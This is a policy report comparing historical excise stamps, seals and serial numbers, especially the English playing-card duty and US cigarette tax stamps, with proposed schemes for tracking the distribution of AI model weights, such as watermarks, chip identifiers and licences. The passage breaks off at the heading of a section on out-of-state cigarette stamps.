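# Excise Stamps, Seals and Serial Numbers as Models for Tracking AI Model Distribution

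## How a mark controls a trade, and what changes when the good is a file

An excise stamp is a small printed label that a government requires on a taxed product, such as a bottle of whisky or a pack of cigarettes, as evidence that the tax has been paid. Governments have used such marks for more than three centuries. They also use seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and serial numbers, which link a single item to its maker and its route to market. Engineers and policy researchers now propose related devices for artificial intelligence (AI), and a few are already in use: hidden signals inside AI models, chips that report where they are or what they are running, and licences to hold a model or pass it on. Both the old and new schemes aim to keep some control over a product after it leaves its maker. But an AI model is a file, and anyone with a computer can copy a file for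 almost nothing, whereas a factory has to make each cigarette from scratch.

### Taxing at the factory gate

An excise is a tax on a particular good, which the state usually collects from the maker or first seller. England introduced its first in 1643. Unlike customs duty, which falls on goods at the border, an excise falls on them inland, when a firm makes or sells them, as *The development of modern revenue controls on alcoholic beverages* (Godden and Allen, 2017) explains. Many excises are a fixed sum per unit, such as the American federal tax on cigarettes, which was 39 cents a pack when Hines wrote *Excise Taxes* (2007). The same paper reports that excises brought in an average of 12 per cent of government revenue across the wealthy countries of the OECD in 2000.

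Excises appeal to treasuries because few firms make the taxed goods. A tax office that tried to collect from smokers would have to watch millions of people, while one that collects from cigarette makers only has to watch a few factories. *Excise Taxation for Domestic Resource Mobilization* (Cnossen, 2020) puts the cost of raising a given sum by excise at about a quarter of the cost of raising it by value added tax. Officers can count goods physically, with meters or bar codes, and the state can station staff in large plants so that nothing leaves without their consent. According to World Bank guidance summarised in *What do international authorities recommend to address the illicit trade in tobacco* (Cho, Bayly and Scollo, 2019), goods are usually taxed when they leave the factory or, for imports, the customs warehouse. So few firms operate at these points that excise officials know them.

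Tax is harder to enforce once goods leave the factory, because taxed and untaxed bottles look alike and there are far more shops than factories. A duty mark is a stamp, label or printed card that stays with the goods as evidence that the tax was paid, so payment can be checked where no tax officer was present. One example was the English duty ace, an ace of spades that showed the tax on a pack of playing cards.

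### The jobs of a mark

ISO (2025), the international standards body, distinguishes several functions of tax stamps in a draft revision of its guidelines on them. A stamp shows that tax has been paid. An authority that controls how many stamps a distillery receives can also check that number against the bottles the distillery makes or sells, which is called reconciliation. A stamp can identify the firm that applied it and the place where it was applied. If it breaks when someone peels it off or opens the bottle, it works as a tamper-indicating seal, which reveals an opening but does not prevent it. If it carries a unique number, inspectors can tell one bottle from every other. Where firms also record that number at each step of the supply chain, the authority has a track-and-trace system and can follow the bottle from factory to shop.

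A mark that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. Many countries have replaced tax stamps with fiscal stickers, labels that typically carry a bar code and product details. Cho and colleagues note that these stickers help with audits but do not prove payment. In 2017, Britain's stamp scheme for spirits let producers print the duty stamp as part of the ordinary bottle label. Godden and Allen found that this kept costs down but did nothing to stop someone refilling the bottle with untaxed spirit. The stamp on a refilled bottle is still genuine, and ISO accordingly applies the word "authentication" only to the stamp, not to the product underneath.

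Marking also costs money, sometimes a lot relative to the tax. Before the reforms of 1853, most British stamp duties, including those on newspapers, almanacs and hat linings, required a trip to a Stamping Office, and the Great Britain Philatelic Society's *The British Stamping Office and Taxation* describes duties that hardly covered the cost of collection. Godden and Allen reviewed modern alcohol stamps in seven countries and conclude that stamps contribute little without inspectors and penalties. Denmark abolished its stamps on spirits in 2015, and its 2016 revenue from spirits duty was virtually unchanged after inflation. Some of Godden and Allen's other evidence comes from drinks companies, which bear the cost of stamping, so their findings on expense call for more caution than the Danish revenue figures.

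### Permission marks and tracing marks

Evaders forge permission marks and remove tracing marks. An item is illegal without its permission mark, so a shopkeeper with unstamped cigarettes has a reason to get forged stamps. A tracing mark shows where an item came from. Someone who has diverted lawfully made goods, meaning moved them to a place or buyer they were not authorised for, therefore has a reason to remove it.

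Everyone who handles a stamped bottle, honest or not, has a reason to keep the stamp intact, because the bottle is contraband without it. Few people have a reason to protect a tracing mark. The issuer wants it to survive, but the people who hold the item would gain if the mark were lost or would not notice.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a paper about signals hidden in AI-generated text, images and sound. A traditional watermark shows that something is authentic, so it should be hard to forge, while a watermark on AI output shows that the output is synthetic, so it should be hard to remove. Their discussion also contains a way to make a weak tracing mark useful, which is to treat it as a permission mark. Software can attach a signed record of origin to a picture, but a user can easily delete the record before posting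 it. Deletion stops being useful only if the person checking treats a missing record as grounds for suspicion. For that to be fair, honest photographs need records too, so everyone must mark everything.

Tax authorities can put a unique number on every tax stamp, as ISO recommends. A smuggler who scrapes off the number also spoils the stamp.

### When forging pays

Whether anyone forges a permission mark is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a forger makes n marks. Each saves tax of t and costs c to produce. Equipment costs F, whatever the size of the run. With probability p the authorities catch the forger, who then pays a penalty S. Forging pays if

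n(t − c) > F + pS

The left side is the gain from the run. The right side is the cost of the equipment plus the average penalty, which the forger has to recover. The formula overstates the forger's gain, because in practice the forger must share the tax saving with smugglers and shopkeepers. It follows the economist Gary Becker's model of crime. As FindLaw summarises the model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is positive, and likelier or harsher punishment can deter them.

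Suppose a country taxes cigarettes at $2.00 a pack. A false stamp costs $0.20 to print, so each one gains the forger $1.80. The forger must also spend $50,000 on equipment and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $400,000 penalty, which adds an expected $40,000. Forgery is therefore profitable once the gains exceed $90,000, which happens above 50,000 stamps.

| Policy | Gain per false stamp | Costs to recover | Forging pays above |
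|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.80 | $90,000 | 50,000 stamps |
| Double the penalty, to $800,000 | $1.80 | $130,000 | about 72,200 stamps |
| Halve the tax, to $1.00 | $0.80 | $90,000 | 112,500 stamps |
| Raise the penalty to $1,525,000 | $1.80 | $202,500 | 112,500 stamps |

Halving the tax deters forgery more than doubling the penalty does, and the state would have to raise the penalty almost fourfold to get the same effect by punishment alone. The difference is greater for large operators, because the tax t is multiplied by the size of the run and the penalty S is not. To deter a forger who can sell a million false stamps, the state needs a penalty of at least $17.5 million or a tax of 29 cents or less. At a tax of 20 cents no run is profitable, however weak the police. But the tax cut also applies to legally stamped packs, so halving the tax on 100 million of them loses the state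 $100 million. A fine for each forged stamp avoids that loss, because it grows with the run and can deter large forgers without a tax cut. If a forger has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, a fine of $18 a stamp cancels the $1.80 gain at any scale, provided the forger can pay.

Turkey is a rough real-world example. It put stamps on all alcoholic drinks in 2006. According to World Health Organization figures in Godden and Allen, untaxed and other unrecorded drinking fell from 2.0 litres of pure alcohol per person in 2005 to 0.6 in 2010, then rose to almost 1.0 in 2012. Godden and Allen attribute this increase mainly to sharp tax rises, which is the effect the formula predicts. But their price evidence only weakly supports that explanation. A popular Scotch cost 52 per cent more in 2015 than five years before, while prices in general had risen 46 per cent.

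*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) applies a fuller version of this calculation to banknotes. In its model, a counterfeiter earns the face value of the notes that pass, minus production costs and the expected penalty, and nobody forges notes below a certain face value. The counterfeiter also chooses how good a fake to make, and the public chooses how carefully to check. In the model, easier checking reduces counterfeiting. Canada's experience is consistent with this. After it introduced coloured notes in the 1970s, the rate at which fakes turned up in circulation temporarily fell by between 93 and 99 per cent, depending on the note.

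Tax stamps lack part of this defence. A shopkeeper who accepts a false banknote loses its value and so has a reason to examine it, but a smoker who buys a pack with a false stamp loses nothing and may have paid less. Paid inspectors therefore do most of the checking, and p is roughly limited by how many of them there are.

### When the good is a file

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they define how the model behaves. Anyone with the file that stores them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model.

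A model can spread in four ways. The developer can release it. A thief can steal a copy, or an insider can leak one. A lawful holder can resell it as a file or as a service built on it. A rival can also train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation and doesn't require a copy of the file. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives distillation, further training and use behind another firm's service as reasons models are hard to trace.

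Excise works at the factory gate because every new item has to pass through it. This is true of model weights only until the first copy gets out. Few firms can train a leading model, but anyone who has the file is in effect another factory, because they can copy it perfectly.

Copying a file also copies any mark in it. Ten thousand copies of a marked model carry ten thousand identical, genuine marks, so reconciliation is no longer possible, because the authority that issued the mark cannot use it to tell how many copies exist. A developer could put a different mark in each customer's copy to trace a leaked file to the customer who lost it, but the number of copies would remain unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month from the website Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such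 figures are a poor substitute for a count of copies, since one download may supply a whole company and another may be the same user starting again. The stamp trade has met this problem on a small scale. ISO advises tax authorities against supplying stamps as print-ready electronic files, which it calls a soft target for alteration, duplication and diversion.

Copying also changes the forger's condition. If a permission mark travels with the file and isn't tied to a particular holder, c and F fall almost to zero and the condition becomes nt > pS, where t is now the value of an unlicensed copy to its user. Security printing relies on convincing fakes being hard to make. Without that difficulty, only inspection and punishment remain, and a model on a private machine never passes through a shop where an inspector could look at it.

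A smuggler has to strip the tracing mark from every carton, but someone who strips a mark from a set of model weights only has to do it once, because every copy made from the stripped file is also unmarked. How hard the mark is to remove depends on its type. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to weight watermarks, hidden signals that a developer plants in a model, as a way to identify copies even after someone has modified them. It also points to methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, which do not require a planted mark.

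No one can recall a model file once it is published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no way to roll back all existing copies, and developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer gives up with each download, including the ability to monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. It also acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent audits and less dependence on a few providers. Some of these benefits arise because the developer cannot revoke copies, so users do not depend on its goodwill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

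A tax authority can recover from a compromised stamp much more easily than a developer can recover from a compromised mark in a model file. ISO tells authorities to keep a standby design ready, because issuing a new stamp is the quickest way to make forgeries obsolete. That works because inspectors can refuse the old design. An old model file keeps running, and if somebody learns to defeat its mark, the developer can put a better mark only in later releases.

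### Earlier comparisons

This report's comparison of excise marks with controls on AI models appears to be new. Susser and colleagues come closest on the theory, but they discuss what models produce rather than the models themselves. On hardware, Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* quotes the engineers' association IEEE-USA, which likened the identifiers built into chips to the serial numbers on banknotes.

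Other proposals borrow from taxes and permits for different purposes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on each use of a model at the point of sale. This is close to an ordinary excise, but it is meant to soften the economic effects of automation and would not control who holds a model. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on tradable emission permits instead, but acknowledges that computing power, unlike carbon, is not itself a harm.

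*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a forum post from around 2022 about a possible register of AI chips, is the most direct request for historical precedents. Its author already had fissile material, firearms, cars and real estate in mind, and readers suggested controlled drugs and the tracking of counterfeit goods, but nobody mentioned excise. The author's first criterion for a precedent was that the controlled item be a physical object, which includes chips but excludes model weights.

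## The English playing-card duty, 1711 to 1960

For almost 250 years, makers had to pay a tax on each pack of cards they sold in England and attach a government mark as proof of payment. The Stamp Office, which ran the duty until Victorian times, changed the mark repeatedly. The mark began as a paper label on the wrapping, and a stamp on one of the cards was soon added. It then became a whole card that only the state could print, and finally a wrapper. Most of the changes followed frauds that the old mark had failed to stop. The sums below are in old money, with twelve pence (d) to the shilling (s) and twenty shillings to the pound.

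### From a farthing to sixpence

The Crown taxed cards before 1711. Under a charter of 1628, the Company of Makers of Playing Cards, the trade's London guild, owed 3s a gross, or a farthing (¼d) a pack, in return for a ban on foreign cards. A royal officer called the receiver sealed the packs and kept a third of the money. *Gaming in England, c. 1540-1760* (Tosney, 2008) traces the growth of the trade under this arrangement. An agreement of 1683 let the makers produce between 120 and 185 gross of packs a week, and half as many in December and January. That comes to between 820,800 and 1,265,400 packs a year, or at most about one pack for every five people in England.

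The Stamp Act, in force from 11 June 1711, raised the duty to 6d a pack, twenty-four times the old rate. The makers petitioned against it, pointing out that the duty on a gross of packs they sold for 6s would now be £3 12s, twelve times the price. The International Playing-Card Society gives the same ratio for the cheapest cards and one and a half times the price for the best. The makers also warned that shopkeepers had enough stock to last two or three years and would order nothing new until they had sold it.

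Their argument about the stock had some merit. Until 1 August 1712 the Office stamped existing packs at a reduced rate of ½d, and 480,895 of the 542,727 packs stamped that year were charged only this rate. The annual number then fell below 200,000, presumably in part because shops were still selling packs stamped at the reduced rate. It recovered to 350,000 within five years and reached 420,362 in 1753. It did not exceed 600,000 in any year up to 1775, where Tosney's figures end.

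The Treasury still gained from the change. In a short article for VoxEU, Tosney puts production in 1684 at 1.2 million packs, which would have yielded £1,250 at a farthing each. At 6d each, 400,000 packs yield £10,000. Tosney also suggests that Parliament may have welcomed the fall in output. Constables and magistrates had little success in stopping the poor from gaming, and higher card prices would help to discourage it.

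### Eight officers and thirty-seven masters

Card making was easy to watch. In 1709 the Company listed 107 makers, of whom 37 were masters with their own businesses. The Stamp Office appointed eight "searchers and surveyors" of cards and dice at £40 a year each, so each officer had, on average, fewer than five London masters to supervise.

Makers had to tell the Office where they made cards or face a £50 fine. Every 28 days they declared on oath how many packs they had produced, and every six weeks they paid the duty on them. No pack could leave the premises without a seal. An officer could enter and count the cards, and if some had left unsealed, the maker could forfeit them and pay three times their value. The Office could compare the maker's sworn return with the officer's count, but it depended on both makers and officers being honest.

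It had doubts about both. By early 1714 five of the original eight officers had gone. One of them, Henry Ladyman, was a dice maker who appears repeatedly in the lists of people behind with their duty. A minute of 1714 records a suspicion that officers were stamping more cards than the makers had paid for, and a reminder to the officers that this was a felony. Tosney found no further evidence of this, though makers struggling to pay would have had good reason to offer a bribe.

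According to a complaint by the card maker John Lawe, Lawrence Squibb, the sealer under the old duty, had men break into Lawe's house in 1637 and take the cards. Squibb then offered to sell them back at 42s a gross, when the official charge for sealing was 3s. Other makers described similar treatment.

### Labels and hand stamps

The first mark, in 1711, was a small embossed paper label on the wrapping. The embossing press was too heavy for an officer to carry between workshops, so the Office embossed the labels in advance. People soon found that they could move a label from one pack to another. In about 1720 the Office replaced it with a large printed label that covered the back and ends of the pack and tore when removed, and Parliament introduced penalties for reuse. Neither measure ended reuse, which still came up at a forgery trial in 1743.

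Once a buyer had thrown away the wrapping and its label, an inspector could not tell taxed cards from untaxed ones. From 1712 officers therefore also stamped one card in each pack by hand. At first they could stamp any card, but from about 1718 they used the ace of spades, probably because it lay on top. The hand stamp carried no duty of its own and only showed, for as long as the pack lasted, that somebody had paid for the label.

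The stamp was also cheap to forge. In October 1715 the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, tried John Seal for ordering a counterfeit of the card stamp. An engraver named Street had made it, refusing to take more than 3s 6d, and it proved in court to be an exact imitation. With the duty at 6d a pack, Seal would have recovered his money after seven packs. In the same month the Stamp Office advertised a £10 reward for two people still at large. It accused John Word of making a false stamp and Mary Richardson of marking cards with it and selling them.

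### Getting round the duty without forgery

Some people evaded the duty without using a false stamp. In July 1711, Richard Tustian, a London card maker, accidentally alerted the commissioners of stamps to one way of doing this. Makers printed cards on large boards and cut them up later, and Tustian had many uncut boards in the workshop when the duty began. Tustian asked to pay only the reduced rate on them. The commissioners decided that a board was not a pack of cards, but that any cards cut from it would owe the full duty. They then realized that a maker could send untaxed boards to a shopkeeper, who could cut them into packs without any skill, so they proposed to forbid makers to move any unfinished work off the premises.

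Cards for export were exempt from the home duty if the maker signed a bond promising to send them abroad. Some of these packs came back and were sold in England. In 1718 the commissioners investigated Archibald Vans, who had sold 14 gross of cards to the Bishop of Derry's butler and signed bonds for their export to Ireland. The duty on those 2,016 packs would have been about £50. The commissioners' report has not survived.

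Shopkeepers caught with unstamped cards tended to blame their families. Thomas Sanders was fined £30 for selling three packs, which was 400 times the duty on them. In his 1736 appeal, he blamed his wife's ignorance. In 1741, John Price blamed a young son who had sold some old cards from the shop.

### Thomas Hill's day-book

The best-documented forgery of the sixpenny period came to trial at the Old Bailey in December 1743. Thomas Hill had worked for Richard Tustian, a master card maker who may have been the petitioner of 1711. The prosecution accused Hill of forging the stamped paper that enclosed each pack. Stamp officers had searched Hill's garret and found a rolling press, paints and other materials like those the Office used for its labels.

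They also found Hill's day-book, which recorded his sales on credit. It listed 901 dozen packs, or 10,812, sold since September, but Hill had declared only 7,678 packs to the Stamp Office in that period. The difference was 3,134 packs, or 29 per cent of the credit sales, and the duty on them at 6d each came to just over £78.

This was a rough form of the reconciliation described in the previous section, comparing sales with taxed packs. Hill might have paid duty in August on packs he sold in October, which would have widened the gap without any evasion. But the book omitted cash sales, so the real shortfall could have been larger. A more serious limitation was that, until the search, the Office had only the declarations Hill made every 28 days. His sales were recorded in a private book in a garret.

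A shortfall in duty also did not prove forgery, because Hill could have sold those packs with no label or with reused ones. To show that the labels were false, the prosecution called Mr Pyne, who engraved the genuine design. Pyne pointed out differences in the royal arms. The Irish harp on the Office's stamp had five strings, while the one on Hill's had seven or eight, so faint that they ran together. On the forgery, the strap of the garter was too long and had four extra buckle holes, and the arch of the crown was the wrong shape. Few people buying a pack of cards would have noticed these differences.

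Tustian provided an inside account of the scheme, which neither the book nor the engraver could. He said that Hill had proposed it as a way for them both to profit, and that he himself had paid for the press. He admitted selling four or five thousand packs with the counterfeit stamp, on which the duty would have been £100 to £125. In the thesis, Tosney suggests that Tustian may have turned informer to escape prosecution, but the VoxEU article states this as fact. The jury convicted Hill but recommended mercy, and the court sentenced him to death.

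Tustian said that the partners had used more genuine labels than false ones, which helps to explain how the fraud could run for months. A card maker who stopped buying labels would have attracted attention at once. Hill and Tustian hid the untaxed part of their output by continuing to pay duty on most of it.

Tosney doubts that many forgers worked on Hill's scale, but sees the case as a reason to think that more packs were made than stamped, perhaps many more. According to a parliamentary report of the 1750s, "no duty is so open to frauds". In 1744, shortly after the trial, the Stamp Office merged the label and the wrapper into one piece. The International Playing-Card Society lists the change but gives no reason for it.

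### The state prints a card

Parliament doubled the duty to 1s in 1756, and in 1765 the Stamp Office took over printing the ace of spades. Makers printed the other 51 cards and sent the Office matching paper, on which it printed the aces from engraved metal plates before returning them. The Worshipful Company of Makers of Playing Cards' *Card Design* explains that card makers used wooden blocks, which could not reproduce an engraving's fine lines, and that engraving was expensive and not widely available. Forging the ace therefore required an engraver rather than the 3s 6d stamp forgers had needed before.

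The new ace was more secure and carried the maker's name and the number of the plate that had printed it. It also gave the Office a more reliable count of packs. Under the old rules, the Office had relied on each maker's sworn count. Now it knew how many aces it had sent to each maker, and no maker could lawfully sell more packs than that. An inspector could also tell from any pack whose account to check.

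The duty kept rising, mostly in wartime, and after 1765 Parliament put every increase on the ace.

| From | Wrapper and label | Ace of spades | Total per pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | 6d | none | 6d |
| 1756 | 1s | none | 1s |
| 1776 | 1s | 6d | 1s 6d |
| 1789 | 1s | 1s | 2s |
| 1801 | 1s | 1s 6d | 2s 6d |
| 1828 | none | 1s | 1s |
| 1862 | 3d | none | 3d |

The penalties were as severe as before. *Reaffirming the Law with Regard to Stamp Duty, 1804*, by psychemedia, reprints an Act under which anyone who forged a duty stamp, or knowingly sold goods carrying a forged one, "shall suffer death".

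### Two trials in 1805

In 1805 the Stamp Office brought two forging businesses to court. The first avoided a maker's account altogether. According to psychemedia's *The Case of John Blacklin*, a card maker named Lee supplied packs of 51 cards in plain wrappers to a dealer, John Blacklin, for resale. The aces were delivered separately, sometimes by errand boys, and buyers added them to the packs. Sellers passed the cards off as smuggled French ones. In one sale, a buyer working for the Stamp Office paid 2s for a pack when the full price with duty was 4s.

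The false aces bore the name of Hart, a maker who had given up business in 1794, so no active maker's purchases would look too low. But each ace also carried a plate number. An inspector noticed that the numbers were inconsistent, and the secretary of the Stamp Office found that they did not match the plates listed under Hart's name in the order books. The check was incomplete because the secretary had not looked at the warrants issued to the original engraver.

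Blacklin's lawyers then argued that their client had never sold a pack with a forged stamp, because a pack has 52 cards and Blacklin had sold parcels of 51. The prosecution replied that the parties had bargained for whole packs, however the cards were delivered. The jury convicted Blacklin. The lawyers challenged the verdict, and psychemedia found no record of an execution.

Richard Harding was a licensed card maker with two shops in the West End of London. According to the Worshipful Company, his forgeries came to light because the shops seemed to be doing excellent business, yet he bought few official aces. The Office could make this comparison without seeing his private accounts, because it had a record of its own sales to him and anyone could see that the shops were busy.

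Suspicion of this kind was not enough to convict, so the Stamp Office gathered evidence through Hockley, who printed the official aces. He bought packs from Harding and from Harding's apprentice and found counterfeit aces in them. The apprentice testified to seeing Harding print aces with false stamps and put counterfeit labels on the wrappers. The workshop was behind the house of a grocer and spirit dealer in Green Street, well away from the shop counters. Searchers found about 2,000 forged aces in the hands of relatives and accomplices. At 2s 6d a pack, using these aces would have avoided £250 in duty.

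The attorney general, Spencer Perceval, led the prosecution in person. In September 1805 the jury convicted Harding of forging the ace and of knowingly selling cards that contained it. Newspapers campaigned unsuccessfully for a reprieve, and Harding was hanged outside Newgate prison on 13 November, aged 35.

Hill, Lee and Harding had all worked in the card trade, and Hill and Harding paid duty on part of their output. An outsider would also have had to print the other 51 cards and find shops to sell them. Licensing gave the Stamp Office a short list of people to watch, but the licensed makers were also the people best placed to cheat.

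If Harding had bought genuine aces for most packs, as Hill and Tustian had bought genuine labels, his purchases might have looked normal and the comparison might not have exposed him. Such a rough comparison limits how much of its output a maker can safely leave untaxed, but it can miss small frauds that fall within its margin of error.

### The cut of 1828

By the 1820s the government had concluded that the high duty encouraged evasion. On 2 April 1828 G. Dawson asked the House of Commons to reduce it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Dawson said that a pack taxed at 2s 6d cost only 1s 6d to make, and that revenue had not risen in proportion to the rate. Servants sold used cards, which dealers resold as new. Some makers obtained the stamp for export cards and then sold the packs at home. Forgers abroad copied the English stamp and smuggled their cards in. Dawson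 argued that a lower duty would remove the temptation to evade it.

Sir John Newport thought it odd to start cutting taxes with cards when the duty on fire insurance was so high, and he could not see how cheaper cards would improve public morals. Joseph Hume welcomed the plan. He said foreign factories were making every article that Britain taxed heavily, and he blamed laws that seemed made to be broken. The House agreed to the resolutions.

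In July 1828 the duty was cut to 1s, all of it on the ace of spades. The printing firm Perkins Bacon produced a new ace for the Stamp Office, so ornate that it resembled a banknote, and the public called it "Old Frizzle". The cut reduced a forger's saving on each pack by 60 per cent, and the new design was harder to copy well. psychemedia's *Old Frizzle* notes that the Act of 1828 kept the death penalty for forging the ace and that Parliament replaced it with transportation for life in 1832.

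An article in *Household Words*, the weekly that Charles Dickens edited in the 1850s, describes how officers accounted for the new aces (reproduced by Dickens Journals Online). The maker paid for a steel plate of twenty aces and sent paper to Somerset House, where the authorities printed the sheets and released them under bond. From time to time an excise officer visited the works and asked to see the remaining aces. The maker paid 1s for each missing ace.

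This reversed the rules of 1711, since the officer no longer had to find out how many packs a maker had sold. The maker owed a shilling for every ace that had left the stockroom, even if it had been lost. Forgery was still possible. A maker who used false aces would have more genuine ones left when the officer called, and would just seem to be selling fewer packs.

### Did the lower duty reduce evasion?

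Dawson gave the Commons no figures for packs or revenue, and the outlines of the duty by the International Playing-Card Society and the Worshipful Company give none for the 1820s. The Board of Trade's *Tables of the Revenue, Population, Commerce, &c., of the United Kingdom*, printed in 1833, list what each stamp duty raised in every year from 1820 to 1831. But revenue is only partial evidence of whether fraud fell. At 1s the Office had to stamp two and a half times as many packs to raise the same money, so revenue could have fallen even if fraud had almost disappeared. A rise in stamped packs wouldn't prove that fraud had fallen either, because cheaper cards attract new buyers as well as people who used to buy smuggled ones.

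The surviving counts from other years allow a rougher test.

| Period | Duty per pack | Packs taxed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1753 | 6d | 420,362 | about £10,500 |
| 1766–75, yearly | 1s | over 400,000 | over £20,000 |
| 1861–62 | 1s | 272,300 | £13,615 |
| 1862–63 | 3d | 732,960 | £9,162 |
| 1863–64 | 3d | 656,020 | £8,200 |

The eighteenth-century pack numbers come from Tosney, and the revenue beside them is the number of packs multiplied by the duty. The Victorian figures come from World of Playing Cards' *The Not-So-Minor Cardmakers of the 19th Century*.

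Dawson's complaint about revenue does not fit the first increase. The duty doubled from 6d to 1s in 1756. A decade later the number of stamped packs had hardly changed, so the yield had roughly doubled too. If higher duty did stop producing more revenue, it probably did so during the increases from 1776 onwards. psychemedia mentions an apparent decline in revenue shortly before the trials of 1805.

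The figure for 1861–62 gives little support to the view that the cut solved the problem. Makers paid duty on about a third fewer packs than in the 1770s, although the duty was 1s in both periods and the population had grown much larger. Card playing may have become less popular, so this is weak evidence about fraud, but it does not suggest that buyers had returned to taxed cards in large numbers.

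Forgery continued. In January 1836 the Old Bailey sentenced Henry Wheeler, a card manufacturer, to transportation for life for possessing 38 impressions from a forged ace of spades die. The duty on 38 packs was £1 18s. The National Archives' catalogue summarises the petitions that followed. Wheeler claimed that a man named Lomas had given him the impressions in a closed paper wrapping and that he had not opened it before the police came. All twelve jurors signed one of the petitions, and the Commissioner of Stamps and Taxes recommended a reduced sentence. Wheeler, by then in New South Wales, received a free pardon in August 1840.

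The case also shows why harsh penalties deterred forgers less than the statutes would suggest. Hill's jury asked for mercy. Wheeler's jury petitioned for it, and even the tax authority came to support it. A would-be forger could reasonably expect less than the full sentence but could not count on it, since Harding was executed.

### Waste cards and the return of the wrapper

After 1828, the evasion that troubled the authorities most was the sale of good cards as waste. Makers could sell spoiled cards free of duty if they first cut a corner off each one, so dealers began cutting the corners off good cards. According to the preamble in the Irish Statute Book's *Stamp Act, 1853*, such packs were "commonly sold". Players evidently accepted the missing corners and the lack of an official ace to save a shilling. Wheeler had used the same loophole as a defence, stating in petitions that the packs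 on the premises were waste.

Parliament responded by narrowing the definition of waste to cards spoiled in manufacture and requiring the seller to prove they had been. All other cards had to be in packs of 52 with a stamped ace. A licensed maker who broke the rule forfeited £20 for each pack, and anyone else £10.

Nine years later Parliament moved the duty mark from the ace to a wrapper. The Irish Statute Book's *Revenue Act, 1862* set the duty at 3d and required the maker to paste the wrapper so firmly around the pack that nobody could take the cards out without destroying the wrapper. A retailer had to write or stamp a name across the duty mark before handing over the pack, or pay £5. A maker who let cards leave the works unwrapped faced a £100 penalty, unless the cards were for export. The Act also defined a pack as any number of cards up to 52, which ruled out the argument Blacklin's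 lawyers had made about parcels of 51.

The change reversed the reasoning behind the hand stamp of 1712. An ace stayed in the pack throughout its use, so an old pack looked as lawful as a new one and a dealer could sell it again. Once someone opened a pack and broke its wrapper, an inspector could no longer tell from the cards whether duty had been paid, but a dealer could not pass them off as new. The owner of a used pack could sell it to a licensed maker, who had to pay the duty again before reselling it.

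By this time the whole system was based on licensing. A House of Commons schedule of April 1830 lists licences for makers of cards and dice alongside the duties. Under the Act of 1862, makers paid £1 a year for a licence, and only licensed makers could obtain wrappers. The fee equalled the duty on only 80 packs, so the licence can hardly have been meant to raise money. Licensing let revenue officers know who was allowed to have the marks. Other sellers of cards also needed a licence until Parliament dropped their fees in 1875.

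In the first year of the threepenny duty the number of taxed packs rose 2.7 times. This is the clearest response to a tax cut in the duty's history, but it had several causes. More people bought cards because they were cheaper, and some who had bought cut-corner or second-hand packs presumably switched to new ones. The stricter rules also brought in goods that had previously escaped the tax. Shops may have delayed their orders until the lower rate began, which would explain some of the fall in the following year. By 1871 makers were producing only 447,528 packs for the home market, according to a trade directory quoted by World of Playing Cards.

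Revenue fell by a third in that first year, because the duty had been cut to a quarter of its former size and the number of packs taxed did not rise fourfold. Revenue took almost two decades to recover. *Stamp Duty on Playing-Cards*, a short notice in the Dunstan Times of March 1881, reports £13,685 from about 1.09 million packs in the latest financial year, almost exactly what the shilling duty had raised from a quarter as many. If the cut was meant to recover enough evaded tax to pay for itself, it failed to do so during those years.

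The duty brought in £32,672 in 1906–7, the Chancellor, H. H. Asquith, told the Commons (Hansard, 1908). In the year to March 1935, British makers paid excise on about 5.94 million packs (Hansard, 1935). At the 1862 rate, the duty on those packs would come to about £74,000. Parliament abolished the duty in 1960, by which time it was more trouble to collect than it was worth, according to the International Playing-Card Society. Makers had been free to design their own ace of spades since 1862, but they kept printing an ornate one because customers expected it.

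## Cigarette tax stamps in the United States

American cigarette smugglers often have an easier option than London's card forgers did. They can buy packs with genuine stamps in a low-tax state and drive them to a high-tax one. Making stamps harder to copy does not prevent this. Studies of American stamps therefore have to distinguish packs with counterfeit stamps from packs with genuine stamps from the wrong place, and most are much better at finding the second kind.

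### Paying before the pack reaches a shop

In California, a distributor buys unstamped cigarettes and state tax stamps, and puts a stamp on each pack before selling it. Wholesalers deal only in stamped packs, according to the *Cigarette and Tobacco Products Guides* from CDTFA, the state's tax agency. The price of the stamp is the tax, so the distributor pays it before selling the pack. The stamp cost 87 cents when the California State Auditor's *Board of Equalization* (2006) described the system. As with other excises, few firms pay the tax. By May 2006, California had licensed 626 distributors, compared with 38,117 retail locations.

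Every state requires tax stamps on cigarettes except North Dakota and two tobacco-growing states, North Carolina and South Carolina. Some cities add their own tax, and New York City and New York State use a joint stamp. Most stamps are thin decals that distributors apply with heat to the cellophane wrapper, a technique from the 1950s. *Use of Tobacco Tax Stamps to Prevent and Reduce Illicit Tobacco Trade* (Chriqui, DeLong and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the states' rules as of 2014, when only California, Massachusetts and Michigan had moved to encrypted stamps.

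California's encrypted stamp holds the distributor's name and address, the date of stamping and the stamp's value in scannable form. CDTFA's *Laws, Regulations, and Annotations* lists these as the legal minimum. An inspector who scans a pack in a shop can therefore check that the stamp is real and see which distributor applied it. The scan does not show where the pack was before it reached that distributor.

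### The stamp from another state

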